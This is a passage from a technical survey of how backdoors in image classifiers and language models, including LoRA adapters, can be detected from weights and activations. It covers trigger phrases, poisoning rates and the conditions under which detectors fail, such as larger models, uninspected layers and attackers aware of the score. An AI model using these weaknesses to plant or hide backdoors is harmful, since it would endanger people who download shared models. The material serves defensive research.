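The singular values below the edge also contain learned information. Removing about 7,000 of them from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, which carry the content that attention passes between tokens, cut its MMLU score from 66.0% to 25.4%. A backdoor could therefore sit below the edge. Thamm and colleagues point out that a network can even learn information that leaves no deviation from randomness, for example when it learns to imitate another network with random weights.

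The baseline also varies within a single model. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) shows two matrices from the same vision transformer, one with 73% of its singular values in the random bulk and the other with 99.73%. Outliers can also come from overfitting rather than useful learning or an attack, and *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses them as a sign of it. A practical detector therefore compares a model's spectrum with those of similar models, because a singular value beyond the theoretical edge is very weak evidence of a backdoor by itself.

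### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested this kind of comparison on a large scale. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models for one task, released some of them with labels, and kept the rest on their own servers to score the teams' detectors. One team trained decision-tree classifiers on norms, ranks, singular values and other statistics. The table shows the classifiers' AUC next to that of the logistic regression, used here without sorting or a reference model.

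| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Logistic regression | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
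| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, but a method that does well in one round doesn't reliably do well in the next. Logistic regression did well on object detectors in round 10 and was close to chance in round 13. The statistics classifier was nearly perfect in two malware rounds and mediocre in the third.

Model size explains some of the failures. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They attribute this to the spare capacity of larger models. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to make conspicuous changes. In a large network, the same effect can come from many tiny changes, which are hard to detect among weights that the main task hardly uses.

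That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. A larger model also yields more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid overfitting. The architectures differ too, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some than in others. Memory is a further obstacle. Another team built a neural network that reads raw weights and ignores the order of the units. On small malware detectors it reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But it needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which are small layers for a language model.

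Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, but performs significantly worse on large, complex architectures. As models grew, the programme had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but it can produce the trigger itself as evidence, while a weight classifier produces only a probability.

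### Checking only the final layer

For image classifiers, a detector can avoid much of the size problem by looking only at the last layer. This layer has one row of weights $w_i$ and one bias $b_i$ per class, and gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot f+b_i$, where $f$ is the vector of features from the earlier layers. In many networks the features are never negative, so large positive weights in the target class's row raise its score for almost any image, as a backdoor must.

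A TrojAI team therefore added up the weights in each class's row and applied Dixon's Q-test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the largest value and the second largest by the range of all the values. If nine classes have sums that range from 1 to 2 and the tenth has a sum of 5, then $Q=(5-2)/(5-1)=0.75$. If the tenth has a sum of 2.2, $Q$ is only 0.17.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, retested this idea on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean classifiers. It caught 64% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones, even with a separate threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. To see why it misses so many, suppose the trigger changes the features from $f$ to $f+\delta$. The target class $t$ beats another class $j$ if

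$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)>0.$$

A larger row sum is only one way to achieve this. Training can also raise the bias $b_t$, or turn $w_t$ towards $\delta$ without making the row much larger overall.

Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, combines up to 62 indicators, including row averages, norms, biases and the angles between rows. It scores each class and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern in clean models. On the same 1,410 models, it caught 97.2% of the backdoors and flagged two clean models, a false positive rate of 0.95%. The paper's abstract gives this false positive rate alongside the full collection of more than 5,000 backdoored models. On the larger benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate stayed the same, but the false positive rate rose to 4.2% overall and 7.1% on two of the four datasets.

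DFBScanner also depends heavily on tuning. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds, and the best version has separate settings for every architecture and dataset. The method assumes that the attacker favours one class. This may not hold in a language model, where the final layer has a row for each token and a payload such as insecure code needn't favour any particular token.

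### Learning from labelled backdoors or from clean models only

Like the TrojAI classifiers and DFBScanner, the detector in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) learns from examples of backdoored models. It compresses each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers by random projection, so that layers of different shapes have the same format. It then applies independent vector analysis, a matrix factorisation that splits the weights of many models into statistically independent sources and matches related sources across the models. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, classifies each model from these sources.

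Hossain and Oates trained 450 small digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, and used 400 to train a backdoor detector and 50 to test it. The AUC was 0.91 on the digit classifiers and 0.89 on TrojAI object detectors, with 144 models for training and 144 for testing. The digit experiment was about as favourable as possible, because every network had the same architecture and every backdoor used the same white square to turn a 0 into a 9, so it doesn't show how well the method detects an unfamiliar attack.

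Some labelled classifiers work on new triggers. In an experiment with small networks that classify pictures of clothing, Reese and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.99 for sorted weights when the training and test models had different triggers. Detection is harder when the task changes. They found that techniques for image models often failed on language models and that teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

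An anomaly detector needs no backdoored examples. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, modelled what clean face-recognition networks look like and treated anything improbable as suspect. They took one layer with 512 by 1,792 weights and split it into 1,792 vectors, whose order doesn't matter. They reduced each vector to 76 numbers with PCA and fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

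$$p(x)=\sum_k \omega_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $\omega_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the weight, centre and covariance of cluster $k$. A network's score is the product of $p(x)$ over all its vectors, and a low score suggests a backdoor. Unnervik and Marcel fitted the mixture to 18 clean networks and got an AUC of 1.0 on 12 other clean networks and 22 backdoored ones with various triggers, positions and pairs of identities.

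This result relies on the clean networks being very similar. They all started from the same pre-trained weights, and fine-tuning changed only the last layers. The best mixture had exactly 1,792 clusters, one for each vector in the layer, which suggests that each vector stayed close to its counterparts in the other networks. Networks with random starting weights would vary much more. The defender must also have the clean training data, know the architecture and train a set of clean networks, which removes much of the reason to download a model. A clean network trained on different faces might look as anomalous as a backdoored one.

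Yu and colleagues tested BARBIE, an existing method that feeds random inputs into the later layers of a network and learns the limits of normal behaviour from clean models. It caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that it raised these false alarms because their clean models came from different random seeds and so varied.

### Class directions in the early layers of a vision transformer

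A detector can compare the classes within one model instead of comparing models. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) does this for transformers that classify images. The final classifier reads the residual stream along one direction $c_i$ for each class. A backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the target class, so it might cause early layers to write unusually strongly along that class's direction.

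Let $W_l$ be the output weights of early layer $l$. For each class, Karayalçin and colleagues calculate the absolute values of the entries of $c_i^{\top}W_l$ and add up those above a threshold $t$, over the first few layers. This gives a score $s_i$. They then compare the two highest scores:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\text{standard deviation of all scores except the top one},\ t\big)}.$$

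The test flags the model if $Z>3$. With a top score of 9, a second score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, $Z = (9-3)/1.5 = 4$, so the model is flagged and the top class is the suspected target.

They applied the test to publicly available backdoored transformers trained on three image datasets, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. The results depended mainly on which attack was used.

| Attack | Trigger | Result |
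|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | Easy to detect |
| BPP | Coarser colour values | Easy to detect |
| SSBA | Faint pattern that differs between images | Often borderline |
| TrojanNN | Small visible patch | Not detected |

This method most easily detects the triggers that are hardest for people to see. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to the way a transformer cuts an image into small squares. A trigger such as warping changes each square slightly, so early layers can recognise it in any one square. Recognising a fixed pattern, however, takes different features in different positions, and the trigger information reaches the token that decides the class only in later layers, which the test doesn't inspect.

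The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. However, the results come from a search over many combinations of threshold and number of layers. WaNet stood out in many of these combinations and SSBA in fewer. A defender would have to choose one combination without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues give no false positive rate for clean models. The method may be most useful alongside defences that look for abnormal attention patterns in vision transformers, because those defences work well for patch triggers but poorly for triggers spread over the whole image.

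## Weight changes between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A defender who knows which base model an upload came from can often download that model too and calculate the weight difference $\Delta W$, which cancels out everything the base model learned before fine-tuning. If a base matrix has components of strength 40, 30 and 20, and fine-tuning adds one of strength 2 in a new direction, the new component is the weakest of four in the fine-tuned matrix but the only one in the difference. The subtraction helps even more with real matrices, which can have more than a thousand strong components before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan found that their monitor's results varied a lot between models without the subtraction.

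Because fine-tuning also keeps the units in their original order, a detector can compare individual rows and directions without sorting anything.

$\Delta W$ combines the effects of any backdoor, the ordinary task that the uploader trained for, and random variation from the starting values and the order of the examples. A detector has to distinguish a backdoor from the other two.

### Five statistics for a LoRA adapter

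A LoRA adapter is already the weight difference, so there is no need to subtract the base weights. For each matrix the adapter changes, its file holds two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, whose product is the weight change, $\Delta W=BA$. The adapter's rank $r$ is often 8, 16 or 32, and $\Delta W$ has at most $r$ non-zero singular values.

A scanner can find the non-zero singular values of $\Delta W$ without decomposing the full matrix. It factors $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^{\top}=Q_AR_A$, where each $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves lengths, so the small $r\times r$ matrix $R_BR_A^{\top}$ has the same non-zero singular values.

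Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculate five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in a layer (query, key, value and output). Let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ be the singular values of $\Delta W$, and let $\pi_j=\sigma_j/\sum_t\sigma_t$ be the share of each in their sum. The statistics are:

- **Largest singular value:** $\sigma_1$.
- **Frobenius norm:** $\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$, the overall size of the update.
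- **Share of the largest value:** $E=\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$.
- **Entropy:** $H=-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j$, which is highest when all the singular values are equal and falls as a few of them dominate.
- **Kurtosis:** $K=\frac1N\sum_i\big((x_i-\bar x)/s\big)^4$, where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the entries of $\Delta W$, $\bar x$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. A few very large entries among many small ones give a high value.

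The table compares two invented rank-4 adapters.

| | First adapter | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 3, 3, 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the largest | 5/20 = 0.25 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| Entropy | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The two updates are equally large, but more than half of the second update's strength is in one direction. If a backdoor is a simple rule that dominates the update, a poisoned adapter should resemble the second update more than the first.

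Five statistics for four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues feed these into a logistic regression, trained separately for each of three model families: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The 400 benign calibration adapters in each family covered eight datasets, including general instructions, maths problems, code and film-review sentiment. The 100 poisoned ones reacted to the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. The detector correctly classified all 300 test adapters, half of which were poisoned.

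No single statistic did this. The next table gives the AUC of each one alone on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four attention matrices. Because a backdoor can raise a statistic in one family and lower it in another, each AUC uses whichever direction gives the higher value.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
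| Share of the largest | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Poisoned updates are hardly larger than clean ones, but their values are distributed differently. In Llama, the most informative statistic is kurtosis, which depends on individual entries rather than singular values, so the backdoor is not just one strong direction. The best statistic differs between model families, so a hub would need labelled examples of poisoned adapters for every base model it hosts.

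The perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets, and none was a narrow classifier like the sentiment adapters, the kind of harmless upload most likely to resemble a backdoor. The attackers also did not try to evade the detector. The adapters changed only layer 21, the layer the detector inspected. Clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart when they changed layer 3 or 9 instead. Real uploads often change every layer, so someone scanning them would have to choose which layers to inspect.

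Sometimes the weights reveal the payload. The poisoned Llama adapters made the model write "HACKED". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the output matrix's update and checked which vocabulary tokens it promotes. With 5% poisoning, a token from the "HACK" family ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, such a token almost never reached the top 20, and in clean adapters it never did.

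### Fainter traces in a larger model

Lelle got much worse results when moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to one with 7 billion. Lelle's adapters changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in all. Some were attention matrices, and the others belonged to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Lelle tried 19 statistics. The best on the smaller model starts with the size of each update,

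$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the dimensions of the matrix, and then takes the standard deviation of these sizes over all 196 matrices. A high value means that the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. The table shows the AUC of this and three other statistics.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
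|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of update sizes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Mean update size, all matrices | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Mean update size, MLP only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean entropy, MLP only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Clean and poisoned adapters tested | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

Lelle traces the fall to random seeds. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, poisoning raised the standard deviation of update sizes by an average of 4.6 millionths, while clean adapters with different seeds varied by about 1.1 millionths. On the 7-billion-parameter model, poisoning raised it by only 0.53 millionths, while clean adapters varied by 2.1 millionths. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 4.2 to about 0.26. Every 7B adapter trained with seed 1 scored lower than every one trained with seed 2, regardless of how many poisoned examples each was trained on. A defender doesn't know which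 seed an uploader used, so can't correct for it.

The larger model's backdoors were not weaker. Fifteen poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 96%, whereas the smaller model needed 23 to pass 90%. Lelle suggests that the larger model is already closer to doing the task, so training moves its weights less, but didn't test this.

The comparison between the two model sizes isn't quite fair. Three of the 19 poisoned 7B adapters were each trained on only three poisoned examples, and their backdoors worked about 6% of the time, so missing them is hardly a failure. But the three trained on 15 poisoned examples had working backdoors, and their average score matched the clean adapters' average.

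Factors other than scale also break these statistics. On Llama 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the standard deviation of update sizes was close to useless, but the mean size separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. That result is weak evidence because it rests on three adapters of each kind. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics. Even within one base model, the alarm threshold depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed all the poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones of rank 32.

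Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about what a backdoor looks like. Lelle found that the size of the updates mattered most, and rejects a dominant singular direction because the statistics that measured such concentration directly had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. That conclusion is too strong, because the entropy of the MLP updates reached an AUC of 0.92 on the same adapters and was lower in the poisoned ones, as concentration would predict.

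The disagreement may come from where the adapters could store the backdoor. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by 2% to 3% and the attention updates by about 1%. Lelle also ran a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last matrix in the MLP blocks cut attack success from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing those of the value matrices in attention never cut it below 47%. The adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues changed only attention matrices in one layer, so the whole backdoor had to fit there and may have left a more concentrated trace.

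A trained combination of statistics might still work at 7 billion parameters. Lelle tested each statistic separately, and the individual statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were also mediocre before a logistic regression combined them. But their largest model had about 3 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that the combination works on larger models.

### Direct edits and harmless fine-tuning

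Attackers can also edit the base model's matrices directly instead of using adapters. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compared such edited models with their originals using two tests. The first flags a changed matrix if one singular value of its weight change $\Delta W$ dominates. The second flags a matrix if any row of $\Delta W$ is more than three standard deviations longer than the average row.

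| Edited model | Changed matrices flagged by singular values | Flagged by row length | Highest row score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 226 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 42 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 92 |

Checking row lengths detected every changed matrix. But the edited Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models did not produce the attacker's output when Tanveer tested them, so only three of the table's six rows describe working backdoors.

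The enormous scores are less impressive than they look. Suppose an attacker changes one row out of $N$ by a length $a$ and leaves the rest alone. The mean row length is $a/N$, the standard deviation is $a\sqrt{N-1}/N$, and the score of the changed row is

$$\frac{a-a/N}{a\sqrt{N-1}/N}=\sqrt{N-1}.$$

The size of the edit cancels out of the score, so an edit a thousand times smaller would score the same. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and $\sqrt{51{,}199}=226.27$, which is exactly the maximum score that Tanveer reports. The score is high because almost nothing else in the matrix changed. Row comparison is therefore very good at catching small edits to an otherwise untouched copy of a model.

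Ordinary fine-tuning removes that advantage because it changes all the rows. Tanveer trained a poisoned version of Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA, and a harmless version with the same LoRA settings but about half as many examples. Each fine-tune changed 196 matrices. The highest row score was 14.64 for the poisoned model and 14.08 for the harmless one, and Tanveer's rule flagged both. A test with only one model of each kind gives little information about error rates, but it shows that an unusual difference from the base is not enough to establish that an uploaded model is poisoned. A defender also needs to know how harmless fine-tunes of the same base differ from it.

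### Finding the trigger in the weight change

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compares the weights of the base model and its fine-tuned version separately for every token in the vocabulary. The method aims to identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, but no poisoned examples.

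Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. The question may include a wrong suggestion, for instance that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the model should still answer "Lima". When the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees with the suggestion. The tokenizer splits this trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

If fine-tuning has trained a model to detect "ledger", the matrices that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. The method looks for such a token in four steps.

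**1. Represent each token as the layer receives it.** A token enters the network as a fixed vector, its embedding, but by layer 8 that vector looks quite different. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token $k$ after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", and averages the input to each layer $l$:

$$x_l(k)=\frac15\sum_{c}\mathrm{norm}_l\big(h_l(c,k)\big).$$

Here $h_l(c,k)$ is the residual stream at token $k$ after opening $c$, and $\mathrm{norm}_l$ is the rescaling that layer $l$ applies before its matrices. A defender computes these vectors once and reuses them for every suspect.

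**2. Measure how strongly the weight change acts on the token.** Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect rather than the base model itself. The base still cancels, and so may some of what all fine-tunes have in common. Writing $D_M$ for this difference in matrix $M$, the salience of token $k$ is

$$s_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\|D_M\,x_l(k)\big\|,$$

where $\mathcal M_l$ is a group of matrices that read the residual stream. Each layer has two groups, the query, key and value matrices of attention and the input matrices of the MLP block, and Khilar calls each group in each layer a site. As an illustration, take a site with a single matrix and let its difference be the example from the first section, with rows $(5,4)$ and $(-4,-5)$. A token with the vector $(1,1)$ would have a salience of 12.7, and one with $(1,-1)$ a salience of 1.4. In terms of singular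 values, $\|Dx\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2(v_i\cdot x)^2$, so a token is salient when its vector lies along the strong right singular vectors $v_i$ of the change.

**3. Standardise against clean fine-tunes.** Raw salience is mostly a property of the base model. Khilar ranked the vocabulary by it in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates the salience for every pair of clean fine-tunes (five of them give ten pairs) and converts the suspect's value to a standard score:

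$$z_l(k)=\frac{s_l(k)-\text{mean over clean pairs}}{\text{standard deviation over clean pairs}}.$$

Suppose "capital" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect, and an average of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the clean pairs, so it scores 1. If "ledger" has a salience of only 4.0, but its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it scores 10. Khilar also sets a lower limit on the standard deviation, so that tokens that barely vary between clean models don't get huge scores by accident.

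**4. Take the maximum over sites.** Khilar scans both sites in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps each token's highest score, because averaging would dilute the score of a trigger that left a trace at only one site. The method then outputs the highest-scoring token made up of at least three letters, since punctuation and word fragments would otherwise crowd the top of the list. It would therefore miss a trigger made of digits or very short words.

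For the example, the method returns "ledger", ranked first of 49,152 tokens.

### How well the trigger search works

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the main test. It identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two small language models with quite different architectures). It did the same for all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly. The 14 backdoors cover six trigger phrases, each trained with two or three seeds, and every phrase is two words and a colon. Khilar had already used the two GPT-2 phrases in the experiments that led to the choice of layers, so they weren't completely new to the method.

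Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes. In three models that Khilar tested with both scores, the standardised score found the trigger every time and raw salience never did. In a separate test on six triggers, clean fine-tunes trained on unrelated data worked as well as those trained on the suspect model's task. Replacing the layer-by-layer token vectors with plain embeddings mattered more when attackers had kept the first six layers unchanged than it did for ordinary backdoors. In a set of 12 models, eight of them from attackers who had frozen some or all of those layers, embeddings found an exact trigger token in seven models and the layer-by-layer vectors did so in ten. In the remaining two, the layer-by-layer vectors returned the right word with different capitalisation.

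Word frequency may also explain some of this success, since a word could score higher partly because it appears more often in the fine-tuning data. To make the task harder, Khilar trained each model with five decoy phrases that didn't change its answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Counting the trigger, "ledger" appears in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one. If the phrases are equally common, "ledger" appears three times as often as "tally" during fine-tuning.

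Two of Khilar's other experiments suggest that frequency doesn't fully explain the results. In one, the trigger word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw salience in three backdoored models, but 107th in an honest twin, a model trained on the same phrases without the backdoor. In the other, the reference model had also been trained on the phrases. The method still found a trigger token for four of six triggers, but for the other two it returned a word that appeared only in a decoy. Fine-tuning a model on harmless text that often repeats a company's name might therefore put that name at the top of the list.

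The method finds a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor through further training, the method still ranked the trigger first. A hit therefore suggests that someone trained the model on a trigger, but a user would have to run the model to learn whether the trigger still works.

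Even so, when Khilar deleted the recovered token from incoming prompts to six backdoored models, average attack success fell from 100% to 5% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most half a billion parameters and from one synthetic task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed during fine-tuning, which made the test harder because a trigger would otherwise probably leave its most obvious trace there. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Raw salience also failed in GPT-2, where standardisation fixed the problem, so standardisation might work in the larger model too. But Lelle found that as models grew, clean fine-tunes varied more and the trace of the backdoor shrank, which is a reason to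 doubt this. An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to avoid a high score without weakening the backdoor.

Another approach is to train a neural network to learn what to look for in a weight change. Khilar cites an earlier model of this kind that recovered none of 100 triggers. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They learn from adapters trained on small sets of documents, paired with questions about those documents, so they need no labelled backdoors. They achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours.

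## Running a suspect model on clean inputs before release

A weight scan can screen uploaded models with little compute, but it doesn't show how a model processes an input. A defender who runs the suspect model before release can also examine its activations and outputs. The defender still doesn't know the trigger, so these checks use ordinary inputs and look for side effects of the backdoor, such as shifted activations or a tendency to repeat poisoned training examples.

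### Comparing each version with the last

A company that fine-tunes its own model every week can compare each new version with the previous week's. If it trusts the earlier version, it only has to check whether the update changed the model in a normal way, much as software developers run regression tests on each new version of a program. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes MIST, a method for image classifiers that takes this approach. MIST assumes that the company trained the first version on trusted data, but that later data comes from users or automated collection and is too plentiful to inspect fully.

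MIST summarises activations as histograms, which Pasini and colleagues call spectra. A single unit can behave quite differently after retraining even if accuracy stays the same, but the distribution of values across a layer is more stable. For each class $c$, MIST builds a histogram in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean test set and keep the inputs that it assigns to class $c$.
2. Record one layer's pre-activations (its values before the non-linear step) and rescale them to lie between −1 and 1.
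3. Count how many values fall into each bin and divide by the total.

If $S_c$ and $S'_c$ are the histograms of the old and new versions, the distance for class $c$ is $x_c=\|S'_c-S_c\|$. A model with $C$ classes gives a vector $x$ of $C$ distances.

Clean fine-tuning also moves the histograms, so MIST has to learn how far. It splits the original trusted data in half, trains a network from scratch on one half, fine-tunes it on the other and measures the distances. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times with different splits. From these simulated updates MIST estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the distances, and then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of the real update:

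$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

This measures how unusual $x$ is, given how much each class normally varies and how the classes vary together. If the clean distances were Gaussian and their covariance known exactly, $D^2$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $C$ degrees of freedom. MIST raises an alarm when $D^2$ exceeds the 99.9th percentile of that distribution, which is 29.6 for ten classes. It estimates the covariance from fifteen simulated updates, which is very few for ten classes, let alone the 43 in one of the datasets. MIST therefore uses a shrinkage estimator to stabilise the estimate, but the true false positive rate may still differ from 0.1%.

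As an example, take a two-layer network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The first layer computes the pre-activations and the second picks the class. With four bins, the histograms might be:

| Predicted class | Old version | New version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.16 |

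Suppose that in simulated clean updates both distances average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.8. The cat distance is then normal, and the dog distance is three standard deviations too high:

$$D^2=\frac{0^2-2(0.8)(0)(3)+3^2}{1-0.8^2}=\frac{9}{0.36}=25.$$

The threshold for two classes is 13.8, so MIST flags the update. Clean fine-tuning usually moves the two classes together, so if both distances had been 0.16, $D^2$ would be only 10 and the update would pass. A backdoor that makes the model label every triggered picture as a dog could easily disturb one class more than the other.

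### How well MIST works, and why drift hurts it

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST only on ResNet18 networks and took the histograms from the last convolutional layer, because including other layers made detection worse. For each of four datasets, they made ten clean updates and, for each of eight attacks, ten poisoned updates. They then repeated the test with one extra clean fine-tuning step beforehand, without recalibrating.

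| Dataset | Backdoors caught, single update | Clean updates flagged | Backdoors caught, extra clean step | Clean updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 286 of 320 | 0 of 40 | 297 of 320 | 6 of 40 |

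With clean and backdoored models weighted equally, accuracy was 0.95 for a single update and 0.89 after the extra step. Faces were the hardest, perhaps because the pictures vary so much. The next table lists the same detections by attack, with 40 backdoored models per attack.

| Attack | Trigger | Caught, single update | Caught, extra clean step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Small visible patch | 37 | 37 |
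| Blended | Faint overlaid image | 37 | 39 |
| Input-Aware | Pattern that depends on the image | 37 | 36 |
| Refool | Artificial reflection | 36 | 38 |
| SIG | Faint sine-wave stripes | 30 | 31 |
| SSBA | Invisible pattern that depends on the image | 35 | 38 |
| TrojanNN | Synthetic pattern | 39 | 40 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 35 | 38 |

MIST missed the SIG attack most often. SIG keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, so training may have to change the network less than it does when poisoned images are mislabeled.

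Three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, ABS and FeatuRE, had average accuracies of 0.64, 0.73 and 0.75 on the single updates. They look for a trigger in a finished model and don't use an earlier version. MIST's lead may therefore come as much from having the earlier version as from the histograms.

The extra clean step slightly increased the number of backdoors caught, but it also caused six false alarms where there had been none. Both changes would be expected if fine-tuning keeps moving the histograms away from where they started, because MIST learned its normal range from single updates. In the cat and dog example, a second clean update might bring both distances to 0.18, which would raise $D^2$ to 17.8 and make MIST flag a clean model. At a false positive rate of 6 in 40, a company with weekly releases would wrongly hold back about eight a year, although 40 clean models are too few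 to estimate the rate precisely.

Recalibrating on newer trusted data should reduce the drift, but nobody has tested MIST on a long series of updates. A missed backdoor would also affect later checks, because the company would adopt the backdoored version as its new reference and MIST would check only whether the next update looked normal relative to that version.

### Recovering a trigger that the model has memorised

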